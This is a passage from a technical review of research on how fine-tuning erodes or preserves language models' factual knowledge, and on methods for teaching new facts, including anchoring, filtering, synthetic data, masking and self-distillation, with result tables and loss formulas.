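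Chen and colleagues relate their findings to two earlier proposals. Kotha, Springer and Raghunathan (2024) suggested that fine-tuning changes which task a model infers from a prompt, making it treat other questions too much like those it trained on. Its earlier abilities remain and can return under a different prompt. Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025) used the term "spurious forgetting" for cases where a model seems to have lost knowledge but has lost only its alignment with the task. (This is a different Zheng from the one who studied learning with QLoRA.) Both ideas fit the medical experiment well, since four examples of short trivia answers undid most of the damage.

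These explanations fit the experiments with unknown facts less well. Kaplan and colleagues measured a 15-point loss that depended on unknown facts in the training data, not on the format or the task, so it needs another explanation.

### Interference between similar names

Kaplan and colleagues considered three explanations for how fine-tuning can block facts learned in pretraining. The model might learn a general habit of guessing, as Schulman had suggested. It might run out of room and replace old facts with new ones. Or there might be what they call interference, where each new fact disturbs the stored facts about similar entities.

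To compare explanations for why fine-tuning lowers accuracy on facts learned in pretraining, researchers taught a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model made-up facts about which country a place is in. Some places had names built from pieces of real ones, such as Bergadena, from Bergamo and Pasadena, while others had random codes, such as Loc_fcfb46ee. The model learned both kinds perfectly. With a million new facts, accuracy on real places fell 39 points from its peak when the new places had realistic names, but at most 4 points when they had codes. If the model had run out of room for new facts or picked up a general habit of guessing, the losses should have been similar in both cases.

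The researchers also made intermediate names by replacing one or two tokens of a realistic name with pieces of code. Before training, they measured how similar the model's hidden states for each kind of name were to those for real cities, on a scale where 1 means the vectors point in the same direction. The table shows the results for 10,000 new facts.

| New place names | Similarity to real cities | Accuracy lost on known facts |
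|---|---|---|
| Random codes | 0.45 | 2.1 points |
| Realistic, two tokens replaced | 0.58 | 3.8 points |
| Realistic, one token replaced | 0.64 | 7.2 points |
| Realistic | 0.71 | 10.3 points |

A simplified model of memory explains why similarity should matter. Let k_j be the vector for a new subject, such as Bergadena, and k_h the vector for a known one, such as Milan. If the model learns that Bergadena is in Greece, the score of an answer y to the question about Milan changes by approximately

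η · ⟨u_y, u_a − ū⟩ · ⟨k_j, k_h⟩.

Here η is the learning rate, u_y is the output vector for the answer y, u_a is the output vector for the new fact's answer (Greece), and ū is the average output vector under the model's current predictions. The angle brackets stand for the inner product, which is large when two vectors point in similar directions. Training on Bergadena therefore raises the score of Greece for Milan in proportion to the similarity between Bergadena and Milan. If enough such changes add up that Greece scores higher than Italy, the model no longer answers that Milan is in Italy.

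The evidence for interference is good, but the results with random codes have another possible explanation. A model could learn to guess only when a name looks like a code, and so still answer correctly about real cities for a reason unrelated to interference. The hidden states provide some evidence against this explanation. During training on either kind of name, the states for known cities first drifted by about 5% as the model learned the answer format. They drifted no further with codes, but reached about 11% with realistic names.

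Interference also does not explain every loss. In another experiment, training on highly known facts alone lowered accuracy on weakly known ones from about 16% to 4 or 5%, although the data contained no new facts to interfere with them. When the model did learn new facts, its accuracy fell more on facts it had known imperfectly. The drop was about 21 points for "maybe known" facts, compared with 13 for highly known ones.

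### Changes that the model did not need

Another explanation is that fine-tuning changes the weights too much. Ye, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing the Effects of Supervised Fine-Tuning on Model Knowledge*, trained five Llama models with 7 to 70 billion parameters for one epoch on different numbers of factual questions. They report that, for every kind of training fact, accuracy peaked at only 240 examples and was up to 14 points lower with 1,920.

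That largest drop is the difference between fine-tuning on 240 facts that the model knew moderately well and fine-tuning on 1,920 facts that it didn't know, so both the number and the kind of fact changed. The table, which covers Llama 3 8B, shows the effect of each separately. Its last column gives the result after the researchers took the 20% of weights that fine-tuning had changed most and reset them to their pretrained values.

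| How often the model could complete the training facts beforehand | 240 examples | 1,920 examples | 1,920 examples, weights restored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 55.3% | 45.0% | 54.8% |
| Up to 25% of the time | 58.0% | 52.4% | 58.3% |
| 25 to 50% | 59.3% | 58.8% | 62.2% |
| 50 to 75% | 59.1% | 57.7% | 58.9% |
| More than 75% | 54.0% | 55.2% | 58.7% |

Most of the harm from extra data came from facts that the model barely knew. Extra data on the best-known facts slightly raised accuracy in these runs, which does not fit a universal peak at 240. That number is a poor guide to how much data to use, but the results agree with those of Gekhman and colleagues on which facts cause the harm.

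Restoring weights improved accuracy in every row, by almost 10 points for the model trained on unknown facts. Accuracy on the training questions also improved, so many of the changes made in fine-tuning had not helped the models learn their training data. Ye and colleagues conclude that up to 90% of the changes were unnecessary. But the method is hard to apply, because restoring 40% of the weights still helped the model trained on unknown facts but reduced another model's accuracy to 7%. Restoring 60% ruined all the models.

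The size of a weight change is also a poor measure of its harm. Restoring the 1% of weights that had changed most reversed about 70% of the total change, but the model trained on unknown facts gained less than two points. Kaplan and colleagues similarly found that penalizing weight changes left accuracy on known facts at 78 to 84%, not much better than ordinary SFT. Changes in the model's output probabilities were a better measure. In Ye and colleagues' experiments, accuracy on well-known facts fell as these probabilities moved away from those of the pretrained model.

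### Anchoring the model to its earlier predictions

If drifting output probabilities accompany the damage, a developer can penalise the drift. This is a form of distillation, which means training a model to match another model's output probabilities instead of fixed answers. Here the other model is an earlier version of the same one. Chen and colleagues call their version recall-anchored distillation. Alongside the medical questions, the model reads 10,000 passages of general text in the style of Wikipedia, and at each token of a passage's continuation they compare its probabilities p with the original model's probabilities q. The difference is the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

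KL(p‖q) = Σ_k p_k log(p_k / q_k),

which is zero when the two agree. The full loss is

loss = medical loss + α · average of min(KL(p‖q), τ),

with α = 1.5. The limit τ = 5 keeps a few tokens with very different predictions from dominating the average. Because the model trains with LoRA, switching off the added matrices gives the original model's predictions, so the method needs no second model in memory.

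For comparison, Chen and colleagues tried replay, which trains the model to predict the actual next tokens of the same passages. The table gives exact-match scores on TriviaQA.

| Model | Before SFT | Ordinary SFT | With replay | With anchoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 65.0% | 44.0% | 32.9% | 51.6% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 33.0% | 23.3% | 16.1% | 23.7% |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 30.6% | 1.0% | 3.4% | 9.0% |

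Anchoring recovered a little over a third of Llama's loss but almost none of the larger Qwen model's, whose F1 score fell slightly. It did recover more than half of that Qwen model's loss on TruthfulQA. Medical question scores stayed about as high as with ordinary SFT. Replay lowered the trivia scores of both larger models, so extra exposure to general text cannot explain anchoring's gains. Replay may have pushed the models' answers even further towards long prose, which would lower exact match without any loss of factual knowledge.

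These gains are modest for a model whose main problem is formatting. General prose contains few short answers to questions, so anchoring on it constrains the answer format only indirectly. A few worked examples in the prompt recovered most of the lost answers that Chen and colleagues examined, with no extra training.

Anchoring worked much better against interference. Kaplan and colleagues first trained a model for one epoch on known facts to teach it the format, and saved a copy. They then continued training on known and unknown facts while penalising departures from the copy's predictions on the same examples. On unknown facts, this penalty works against learning because the copy does not predict the correct answer. The model still learned almost as many new facts as with ordinary SFT, falling short by less than 1.5 points. Its accuracy on other known facts fell by only about 2 points from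 its peak, compared with 15 under ordinary SFT. Two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters showed the same benefit, keeping about 95% accuracy on known facts, compared with 85 or 86% after ordinary SFT.

The researchers also fine-tuned the 1.5-billion-parameter model on 15,000 examples from Alpaca, a general instruction dataset. Ordinary SFT lowered its accuracy on a set of known facts from 82.0% to 79.5%, while the anchored model reached 85.2% and followed instructions slightly better. The drop was much smaller than in the experiments designed to produce one, which used equal numbers of known and unknown facts. That mixture is probably harsher than most instruction data.

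A KL penalty that keeps a model close to its original version can also fail to preserve the original's knowledge. Heimann and Jacob (2026), in *Group-Balanced Supervised Fine-Tuning for Knowledge-Intensive Domains*, trained models on questions about housing law and tested whether they could still pick the right legal citation from ten options for places outside the training data. A 9-billion-parameter Qwen model fell from 75 to 58% after ordinary SFT, but only to 63% with a KL penalty on all tokens. Llama 3.1 8B did worse with the penalty, falling from 82 to 67%, compared with 71% after ordinary SFT.

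Their own method changes how much each part of the answer counts. Citations took up 81% of the loss and the legal answers only 5%, simply because citations contain more tokens. Giving answers, citations and surrounding prose equal shares of the loss,

loss = (1/3) · (average answer loss + average citation loss + average prose loss),

helped the models learn the new answers. It did little to protect citations from other places, at 60% for Qwen and 67% for Llama. On another test, it corrected more of the model's existing mistakes than ordinary SFT did, but also broke more facts that had been right. For each additional fact it broke, it fixed about 1.7 more.

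### Training only on what the model knows

Developers who want SFT to teach a task, not new facts, can avoid the conflict by leaving unknown facts out of the training data. Gekhman and colleagues found that this removed most of the damage from long training. They also tried keeping the unknown questions but changing their answers to "I don't know". This made the model's answers more trustworthy but did not make more of its knowledge available. Its accuracy on the test questions it attempted was 61.8% and did not fall with longer training, but it attempted only 56 to 59% of the questions. At best, it answered about 36% of all test questions correctly, compared with 43% after ordinary SFT.

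Freezing part of the network can also keep new facts out. When Kaplan and colleagues updated only the attention weights, the model learned 95% of the known training examples but only 1% of the unknown ones, and its accuracy on other known facts stayed at 93%. When they updated only the feedforward networks, it learned 94% of the unknown examples and its accuracy on other known facts fell to 78%, as with ordinary SFT. However, they write in an appendix that training the whole attention block does not prevent forgetting. This conflicts with these figures, so anyone using the method should test it on their own model.

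Long answers are harder to filter because one response can mix known and unknown facts. Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026), in *Stick to What You Know*, therefore split the responses in an instruction dataset into claims. A language model wrote five questions about each factual claim, and the model to be trained, Qwen3 with 4 billion parameters, answered each question twice before any fine-tuning. The researchers kept a claim if answers to at least two questions supported it and answers to no more than two contradicted it. About 79% of the factual claims passed. A language model then rewrote the responses to remove the claims that failed, or replaced a response with a refusal if too little remained.

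To test the method, Recall Rewrite, researchers asked the fine-tuned models for biographies of 500 people. The average factual accuracy score rose from 34.1% with ordinary SFT to 76.4% with Recall Rewrite. But this score counts a refusal as fully accurate, and refusals rose from 4 to 252.

| Biographies | Ordinary SFT | Recall Rewrite |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals, out of 500 | 4 | 252 |
| Share of claims that the evidence supported | 36.0% | 56.2% |
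| Number of supported claims | 5,061 | 2,561 |

These figures imply that unsupported claims fell from about 9,000 to about 2,000, a large improvement for someone who wants to avoid false statements. But the number of true statements halved, so the method did not make available facts that ordinary SFT had blocked. On a second test about a wider range of subjects, the score rose from 74.4% to 84.1%, but refusals rose from 2 to 55, and the model sometimes refused to describe well-known subjects.

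Becker and colleagues then varied the share of known claims in the training responses while keeping the number of refusals in the data constant. The models refused 4 biographies when all the claims in their training data were unknown, 13 when half were known, and 214 when all were known. The proportion of supported claims was 39% in the first two cases and 52% in the third. Almost all the benefit therefore came from removing the remaining half of the unknown claims, whereas Gekhman and colleagues measured a steady effect with short answers. If this result holds for other models and datasets, a filter that misses many unknown claims may achieve little.

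### Correcting only the wrong answer

A developer who needs to add facts cannot leave them all out, but can avoid changing anything else about the model's responses. Fu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Feeling of Knowing in Large Language Models*, tried this with on-policy SFT, which trains a model on responses it has written itself. For a question about who wrote *Pride and Prejudice*, the model might respond that the book is a nineteenth-century novel and that the author was probably Charlotte Brontë. The researchers replace only the name with "Jane Austen" and leave the rest of the response as it was. They compute the loss on the answer alone,

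loss = −Σ_i log P(a_i | question, response before the answer, a_1, …, a_(i−1)),

where a_1, a_2 and so on are the answer's tokens. If the original answer was right, they train on it unchanged.

They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on 5,000 TriviaQA questions, about a third of which it had answered wrongly at first, and tested it on 1,000 others.

| | Training questions | Other questions |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 68.0% | 67.2% |
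| Ordinary SFT | 87.4% | 54.6% |
| On-policy SFT | 96.6% | 67.9% |

Ordinary SFT lowered the model's accuracy by almost 13 points on questions outside its training data. It also made the model worse at judging which questions it could answer, and the model then claimed it could answer almost all of them. On-policy SFT taught it more of the training answers without lowering its accuracy on other questions. The difference between 67.2% and 67.9% is well within sampling error, so the method preserved the model's knowledge but did not improve it.

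Keeping the model's own wording avoids a change of format, which was the main problem in the medical experiment. It may also reduce interference, because the model can fit each correction with a smaller change to its predictions. The result does not show which of these effects accounts for the benefit. A comparison using the same response format but only known facts would help separate the two effects.

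Fu and colleagues also split the training questions into three parts and trained the model on them one after another. Accuracy on the other questions was 65.9%, 64.4% and 66.1% after the three rounds, slightly below the original 67.2% each time but with no steady decline. Whether the injected facts themselves survive later training depends partly on how a developer teaches them.

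## Teaching a fact through varied text or through distillation

The most common way to make an injected fact more usable is to train on many texts that express it. To teach a model that Marta Oduya wrote *The Glass Ferry*, a developer might add rewordings, questions about who wrote the book and what Oduya wrote, a list entry, and an instruction to a librarian to shelve the book under O.

These additions may help by changing how the model stores the fact, because it can no longer rely on one wording to predict the answer. But they may also help just because they contain the answers to the test, like the reversals that Lampinen and colleagues added to their training data. In that case, the model doesn't need to infer the answers from the original fact.

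### One sentence or 24 examples

In *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment that helps separate these effects. They invented 247 facts, most of which contradict common knowledge, and taught them to Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters. One fact was that a metal called Zorvathine melts when cooled below −10 °C.

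In one condition, the model trained repeatedly on this statement in two fixed formats. In the other, it trained on 24 different examples, which included rewordings of the fact, questions about it with answers, descriptions of its consequences in practical situations, and contrasts with the ordinary rule it breaks. The test used new questions of five types.

| Type | What the question asks about Zorvathine | Right answer |
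|---|---|---|
| Recall | How it changes phase | It melts below −10 °C |
| Paraphrase | What happens to it below −10 °C | It melts |
| Application | How to turn the solid metal into liquid | Cool it below −10 °C |
| Composition | Whether a vessel made of it could hold liquid nitrogen and stay solid | No, the cold would melt it |
| Counterfactual | How it responds to cooling, compared with an ordinary metal | It would melt |

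The composition question requires combining the injected fact with one the model had already learned, that liquid nitrogen is extremely cold. It is easier than the chaining questions of Dai and colleagues, which require combining two injected facts.

O'Neill and colleagues graded every answer twice. Strict grading required the conclusion that the question asked for, while lenient grading also accepted an answer that stated the fact without drawing the conclusion. A model that responds to the question about the vessel by saying only that Zorvathine melts below −10 °C passes the lenient test and fails the strict one. The difference,

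accuracy gap = lenient accuracy − strict accuracy,

measures how often a model states a fact that it fails to use. The gap was 26 to 28 percentage points after training on the repeated statement and 3 to 4 points after training on varied examples. This held for both model sizes with LoRA, and for the smaller model with full fine-tuning. A model that never mentions the fact also has no gap, so the measure means little without the strict scores. Those were higher with varied examples on the application, composition and counterfactual questions.

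Two further runs tested why. Training on the repeated statement for 192 steps instead of 24 kept recall high but did not consistently improve answers to the three harder types of question, so the model had not simply trained too little. The second, more important run used 24 varied prompts that only asked for the fact or reworded it, with no worked applications, and the gap fell from 27.4 to 5.4 points. This training included no practical conclusions for the model to copy, so variety must help in some way besides supplying test answers.

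### Teaching twenty facts in a row

The researchers then taught the 4-billion-parameter model twenty facts one at a time, merging each LoRA update into the weights before starting the next fact. After the last fact, they tested the first nineteen with every type of question except the counterfactual one. Strict accuracy was 1% when the model learned every fact from a repeated statement and 46% when it learned them from varied examples. On a second set of invented facts, the figures were 2.9% and 36.8%.

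Training on varied examples might make a fact harder to overwrite, or it might disrupt previously learned facts less. To separate these effects, O'Neill and colleagues taught a model one fact and then ten more, changing the training data for each stage separately. The table shows strict accuracy on the first fact after all the training, averaged over 24 such facts and three runs.

| Training data for the first fact | Ten later facts taught by repetition | Ten later facts taught by varied examples |
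|---|---|---|
| Repeated statement | 9.0% | 47.8% |
| Varied examples | 7.8% | 44.2% |

Whether the model kept the first fact depended almost entirely on how it learned the later ones, and how it had learned the first made no clear difference. Writing careful examples for one important fact therefore gives that fact little protection if the next update trains the model on a single repeated sentence.

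Varied examples may protect against forgetting indirectly, by changing the weights less. Training on one repeated sentence changed the weights more than the same number of steps on varied examples, and larger changes tend to cause more forgetting. O'Neill and colleagues did not control for the size of the change.

They did test whether successive updates interfere because they use the same directions in the weights. They added a penalty that pushed each new LoRA update away from the earlier ones, but accuracy on application and composition questions was only slightly higher with the penalty (46.7%) than without it (44.4%). The overlap between updates was already below 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1, so there was little overlap for the penalty to remove.

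In 54 cases, a model trained by repetition failed every question about a fact taught earlier. Learning the fact had raised the log-probability of a plain statement of it, and a median of 69% of that increase remained at the end. About two thirds of the wrong answers contained material from a fact taught later. The model seems to have kept some record of the old fact but answered with a more recent one, although the statement's higher probability doesn't prove that any prompt could bring back the answer.

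Training on varied examples also made the model worse at other tasks. After the model was taught twenty single-sentence facts this way, its score on a 100-question test of mathematics, general knowledge and following format instructions fell from 81.0% to 62.3%.

### Expanding a small collection of documents

Writing 24 examples for each fact is manageable for a few hundred facts. A company with thousands of pages of manuals needs a method that starts from the documents. Yang, Band and colleagues (2024), in *Synthetic continued pretraining*, used a language model to turn a small collection into a much larger one, in a procedure they call EntiGraph:

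1. Give the language model a document and ask it to list the important entities, such as people, places and concepts.
2. Choose two or three entities from the list.
3. Give the model the document again, and ask it to discuss how those entities are related in it.
4. Repeat this for other pairs and triples, and collect the resulting texts.
5. Continue pretraining the target model on these texts, with the loss on every token and some general text mixed in.

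GPT-4 Turbo used a method called EntiGraph to generate 455 million tokens of text from 265 articles and short books containing 1.3 million tokens, an increase of about 350 times. After training on the generated text, Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters correctly answered 56.2% of 4,609 multiple-choice questions about the documents when it could reason before answering, up from 39.5% before training. Training on the original documents instead lowered its accuracy. Training on paraphrases gave lower accuracy than training on the same amount of EntiGraph text, and adding more paraphrases soon helped little.

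The untrained model scored 60.4% when a search system put passages from the documents in its prompt. EntiGraph training therefore achieved 80% of the gain from retrieval (16.7 of 20.9 points). This comparison makes training look somewhat better than it is, because the 8-billion-parameter model made poor use of the passages. GPT-4 answered 86% of the questions correctly with the right document in its prompt. Combining EntiGraph training with retrieval gave 62.6%, only slightly better than retrieval alone.

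It may seem odd that a model learns more from text that adds no new information. Yang and colleagues explain this with a simplified model in which the learner memorises every relation it reads and infers nothing. Suppose one passage connects *The Glass Ferry* to Marta Oduya and another connects her to Mombasa. When the generator has to discuss the book and Mombasa together, it finds the path between them and writes that the book's author was born there. The learner can then memorise this connection like any other. After t generated texts, the share of all possible connections that the learner knows is roughly

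p + C · (1 − Σ_k μ(k) · (1 − a_k)^t).

Here p is the share that the documents state directly, and C limits how much the generator can add by following paths. The sum runs over groups of connections, where μ(k) is the size of group k and a_k is the chance that one more text supplies a given connection in that group. Easy connections appear before remote ones, so progress slows and then stops when nothing more follows from the documents.

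The formula fits the measured accuracy closely, but it has enough adjustable values to fit many smooth curves. The theory also assumes that the generator does all the reasoning. If it is right, a model trained with EntiGraph answers a chaining question because it has read the conclusion in its training text. This is useful to a customer but doesn't close the Knowing–Using Gap.

### Active Reading

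EntiGraph's prompt produces the same kind of text about every document. Lin, Berges and colleagues developed a method called Active Reading at Meta (*Learning Facts at Scale with Active Reading*, 2025), in which a language model first proposes ways to study a particular document, such as a timeline for a historical period, a set of questions or an analogy. It then applies each strategy separately to produce a training text. In one version, the prompt also describes the kind of test to come, and the model generates some possible test questions before it proposes strategies.

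Lin and colleagues compared this with simpler methods. For each kind of synthetic text, they trained the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 on about 4 billion generated words. One test had 3,449 obscure questions with answers in Wikipedia. The other had questions about companies' financial reports. Some of these questions only require finding a stated figure, and others need calculation or logic.

| Training text | Wikipedia questions | Finance, stated information | Finance, all questions |
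|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.4% | 3.9% | 6.0% |
| Original documents, repeated | 15.9% | 18.4% | 10.5% |
| Paraphrases | 25.7% | 43.9% | 17.6% |
| Generated questions and answers | 47.9% | 44.2% | 17.2% |
| Active Reading, no test described | 63.3% | 66.2% | 26.8% |
| Active Reading, test described | 66.3% | 61.5% | 25.2% |
| None, but with the right document in the prompt | 65.9% | 84.7% | 44.4% |

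Active Reading did about as well as putting the document in the prompt on the Wikipedia questions, which mostly test direct recall. It did much worse than that on the full set of finance questions, where a model often has to work with the figures. A larger Llama model scored 90.6% on the Wikipedia questions with the document in its prompt, so the 65.9% isn't a ceiling.

Active Reading led to higher accuracy even though the generated question-answer pairs contained the needed fact most often in a sample of 100 Wikipedia questions, so coverage of the answers does not explain its advantage. Its texts about one document shared fewer phrases with each other, and Lin and colleagues think this diversity explains the result. However, they did not vary diversity on its own, and the methods' texts also differ in length and coherence.

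The 8-billion-parameter model scored higher after training on texts it had written itself (66.3%) than after training on texts from the stronger 70-billion-parameter version (62.3%), possibly because its own wording was easier to learn from.

The method uses four billion words of text for 3,449 questions, or more than a million words per question, although the documents also contain many facts that the test doesn't cover. Adding other Wikipedia documents, up to 16 times as many as before, greatly reduced accuracy on the original questions. Lin and colleagues largely solved this by raising the learning rate thirtyfold and mixing in much more ordinary pretraining text. It is still unclear why the ordinary text would help a model learn new facts.

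The researchers then applied Active Reading to 6 million Wikipedia articles and trained on 8 trillion tokens in total, half of them ordinary pretraining text. Training at this scale is closer to a second pretraining than to fine-tuning. The model's score on SimpleQA, a test of obscure facts, rose from 7.3% to 23.5%, above the 17.1% scored by a Llama model with 405 billion parameters. Its score on TriviaQA, which tests more familiar facts, rose only from 64.3% to 68.5%.

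### Corrupting the input instead of rewriting it

Pulivarthi, Bhushan and colleagues (2026), in *KItCAT*, looked for a way to vary the training text without generating any. Their method replaces some of the input tokens with a mask symbol or with random tokens, and still trains the model to predict the original text. Take the sentence "Michael Chen continues to lead product development as the Chief Scientific Officer." In one pass, the model may see a mask in place of "Chen", "as" and "Chief". It must still predict "Scientific" after the masked "Chief". In the next pass, the gaps are somewhere else. The loss is

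loss = −Σ_t log p(s_t | s̃_1, …, s̃_(t−1)),

where s_t is the original token at position t and the tokens marked with a tilde come from the corrupted copy.

This method prevents the model from relying on one exact sequence of earlier words. For example, it would sometimes remove the cues that the models trained on Allen-Zhu and Li's biographies wrongly relied on. But the text stays in its original order, so the method adds no reversed statements of a fact and no new ways of asking for it.

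The researchers estimated how much computation several methods required on a set of documents about 24 fictitious companies. They trained Mistral, a model with 7 billion parameters, using LoRA. A petaFLOP in the table is 10¹⁵ arithmetic operations.

| Training method | Cost, including text generation | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original documents | 20 petaFLOPs | 13.6% |
| Original documents, masked | 30 petaFLOPs | 27.6% |
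| Paraphrases | 198 petaFLOPs | 27.4% |
| EntiGraph | 295 petaFLOPs | 36.1% |
| Paraphrases, masked | 297 petaFLOPs | 43.4% |
| EntiGraph, masked | 295 petaFLOPs | 53.1% |

Masking the original documents matched paraphrasing with about 15% of the compute, and masking the EntiGraph texts raised accuracy by 17 points with no extra compute. The paraphrased and EntiGraph collections are harder to compare because the EntiGraph collection had about twice as many tokens. The estimates also leave out the compute needed to read the source document each time the generator writes a text, so generation probably took more compute than the table shows.

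These gains depended heavily on the model. Masking raised average accuracy across four sets of documents from 17.6% to 25.9% for Mistral, but only from 17.8% to 19.9% for the 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 and from 13.9% to 14.8% for the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2. Corruption takes few resources, so it is worth trying on documents that a developer plans to train on anyway. The results don't support using it in place of varied text.

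### Distilling a fact from the prompt into the weights

Distillation can also train a model to answer as it would with a fact in its prompt. Two copies of the model, a teacher and a student, receive the question "Who wrote *The Glass Ferry*?", but only the teacher's prompt contains the fact about Marta Oduya. Training moves the student's next-token probabilities towards the teacher's. In recall-anchored distillation, by contrast, the teacher has no information that the student lacks.

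Distillation compares the two copies' predictions on the same response text. The teacher writes this text in off-policy distillation, while the student writes it in on-policy distillation. In the on-policy case, the teacher's probabilities show how a model with the fact would have continued the student's response at each point. This trains the student on the kind of text it will produce later, including its own mistakes.

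O'Neill and colleagues tried both kinds of distillation in their experiment with twenty facts. Accuracy on the earlier facts was 13% after off-policy distillation and 27% or 31%, depending on the loss, after on-policy distillation. All three results fall between those of SFT on repeated statements (1%) and SFT on varied examples (46%).

Distillation and SFT used the same 24 prompts per fact but different answers. The SFT answers came from Claude Sonnet 5, a far stronger model from Anthropic, while the teacher in distillation was the 4-billion-parameter model itself. SFT may therefore have done better partly because its answers were better.

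### Why a student's own text may never contain the fact

Cho, Jeon and Choo (2026), in *Adaptive-Policy Distillation*, identified two reasons why on-policy distillation can be bad at teaching facts. One lies in the loss. Let p be the student's probabilities for the next token and q the teacher's. The difference can be measured as forward KL, which is KL(q‖p), or as reverse KL, KL(p‖q). On the student's logit for token a, their gradients are

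forward: p_a − q_a

reverse: p_a · [log(p_a / q_a) − KL(p‖q)].

The forward gradient has the same form as the SFT gradient, with the teacher's probability as the target. The reverse gradient is multiplied by the student's probability for the token. Suppose the teacher gives "Marta" a probability of 0.99 and the student gives it 0.001. If we treat all other tokens as one alternative, the forward gradient is −0.99 and the reverse gradient is only about −0.011. At a student probability of 0.00001, the reverse gradient shrinks to about −0.00016. The reverse KL gradient is therefore weakest on the tokens that carry the new fact.

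The other reason is the text the student trains on. If the right answer is the code ABCD and the student starts with X, the rest of its response follows X, so the teacher's corrections don't show it how to continue after A. The student has to get the first symbol right before it can practise the second. Cho and colleagues trained models to memorise 64 random codes and found the expected pattern. Models trained with reverse KL learned slowly whoever wrote the text. Models trained with forward KL on their own text learned short codes but failed on codes longer than a few dozen tokens, which they could still learn from the correct text.

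They then tested models with 8 billion parameters on 40 real research papers, 20 on language technology and 20 on biomedicine, training a separate model on questions about each paper. Scores run from 0 to 1. For the language papers, the score is F1. For the biomedical papers, the model gives a ranked list of answers and gets 1 point if the first is right, ½ if the second is, and so on.

| Training | Llama 3.1, language | Llama 3.1, biomedical | Qwen3, language | Qwen3, biomedical |
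|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.148 | 0.151 | 0.157 | 0.151 |
| SFT on the teacher's answers | 0.485 | 0.446 | 0.373 | 0.373 |
| Teacher's text, written once, forward KL | 0.442 | 0.399 | 0.409 | 0.391 |
| Teacher's text, new at every step, forward KL | 0.515 | 0.464 | 0.430 | 0.413 |
| Student's text, reverse KL | 0.390 | 0.324 | 0.302 | 0.276 |
| Adaptive method | 0.558 | 0.486 | 0.442 | 0.426 |
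| None, but with the paper in the prompt | 0.764 | 0.748 | 0.701 | 0.713 |

On-policy distillation with reverse KL came last among the trained models in every column. Off-policy distillation on a fixed set of answers beat SFT with Qwen3 but not with Llama. *Efficient Knowledge Injection in LLMs via Self-Distillation* (Kujanpää, Marttinen and colleagues, 2024) had reported that distillation was better than SFT across several model families, but the Llama result shows that this advantage is not universal. Having the teacher write new answers at every step improved all four scores, so distillation can also benefit from varied text.

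The adaptive method measures the disagreement between teacher and student at each token and computes

g = 1 − exp(−KL(q‖p) / τ),

where τ sets how large a disagreement has to be before it counts. When g is near 0, the student writes the next token and the loss is reverse KL. As g approaches 1, the teacher takes over the writing and the loss changes to forward KL. With one setting of τ, g exceeded ½ on fewer than 4% of tokens at the start of training, yet Llama's biomedical score rose from 0.324 to 0.469. Most of the response evidently needs no help from the teacher, and the trouble is concentrated in a few names and numbers.

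### A study in which distillation won

In *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026) reached the opposite conclusion about the student's own text. They taught a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model about natural disasters that happened in 2025, after its training data ended. GPT-5 wrote questions and answers from Wikipedia articles about the disasters. The last column of the table covers indirect questions, such as which countries needed humanitarian aid that year.

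| Training | Every detail right | Indirect questions |
|---|---|---|
| Articles | 9% | 7% |
| SFT on questions and answers | 80% | 80% |
| On-policy distillation | 89% | 98% |
| None, but with the right article in the prompt | 91% | 100% |

Indirect questions test whether a model can use a fact, and the model trained with on-policy distillation answered nearly all of them correctly. This is the best result for distillation in any of these studies. The studies differ in design in several ways that could explain why their results disagree.

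| | O'Neill and colleagues | Cho and colleagues | Shenfeld and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| New information | One invented sentence at a time | One research paper | Articles on recent disasters |
| Added to the teacher's prompt | The fact | The paper | The article and the right answer |
| Source of the answers for SFT | Claude Sonnet 5 | The teacher | GPT-5 |
| Time of the test | After twenty updates | After one training run | After one training run |
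| On-policy distillation compared with SFT | Worse | Worse with reverse KL | Better |

The teacher's prompt probably matters most. When Shenfeld and colleagues gave the teacher only the article, the student got every detail right on 75% of questions, compared with 80% for SFT. The teacher can correct the student much more precisely when its prompt also includes the right answer. Both methods also used the answers in this study, SFT as targets and distillation as part of the teacher's prompt. In the experiment by O'Neill and colleagues, only SFT used the stronger model's answers.

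The loss is another likely cause. Shenfeld and colleagues derived their method from reverse KL but found that forward KL worked best in practice. Cho and colleagues found that changing from reverse to forward KL on the student's own text raised Llama's biomedical score from 0.324 to 0.450, about the same as SFT. O'Neill and colleagues' results don't fit this explanation, since their model was slightly more accurate with reverse KL than with forward KL. But they tested facts that had to survive later updates, and a loss that changes the model less may preserve more of what it learned earlier, even if it teaches less.

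Shenfeld and colleagues also updated the teacher during training, using a running average of the student's weights, and found this better than a frozen teacher. Their method used about 2.5 times as much computation as SFT and took four times as long. It also depends on the model using its prompt well. On a set of science questions, distillation was worse than SFT at 3 billion parameters, four points better at 7 billion and seven points better at 14 billion. The 4-billion-parameter model that O'Neill and colleagues used may have been too small to be a good teacher.

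### Learning more or forgetting less

SFT and distillation also differ in how they affect a model's other abilities. *Disentangling Self-Distillation* (Zuin, Huet and colleagues, 2026) compared them in about 1,200 training runs on five tasks, including arithmetic in base 9. Models trained with SFT usually learned the new task best, but they lost more general ability than models that had learned it equally well through most versions of distillation. The teacher's text helped most on tasks that contradicted the model's earlier habits, much as it helped with unfamiliar codes. The tasks taught skills rather than facts, so the results are better evidence for the general trade-off than for any particular way of teaching facts.

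*MixSD* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured the trade-off with invented facts. Its method builds each training answer token by token, taking some tokens from a model with the fact in its prompt and the rest from the same model without the fact. The student then trains on the finished text with the ordinary SFT loss. The table shows results for the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3. General ability is the average of five benchmarks in mathematics, programming and general knowledge.

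| Training | Recall of trained facts | General ability |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 72.2% |
| SFT | 100% | 46.1% |
| On-policy distillation | 99% | 61.8% |
| All tokens from the model with the fact | 100% | 66.7% |
| Half the tokens from each | 97% | 72.4% |

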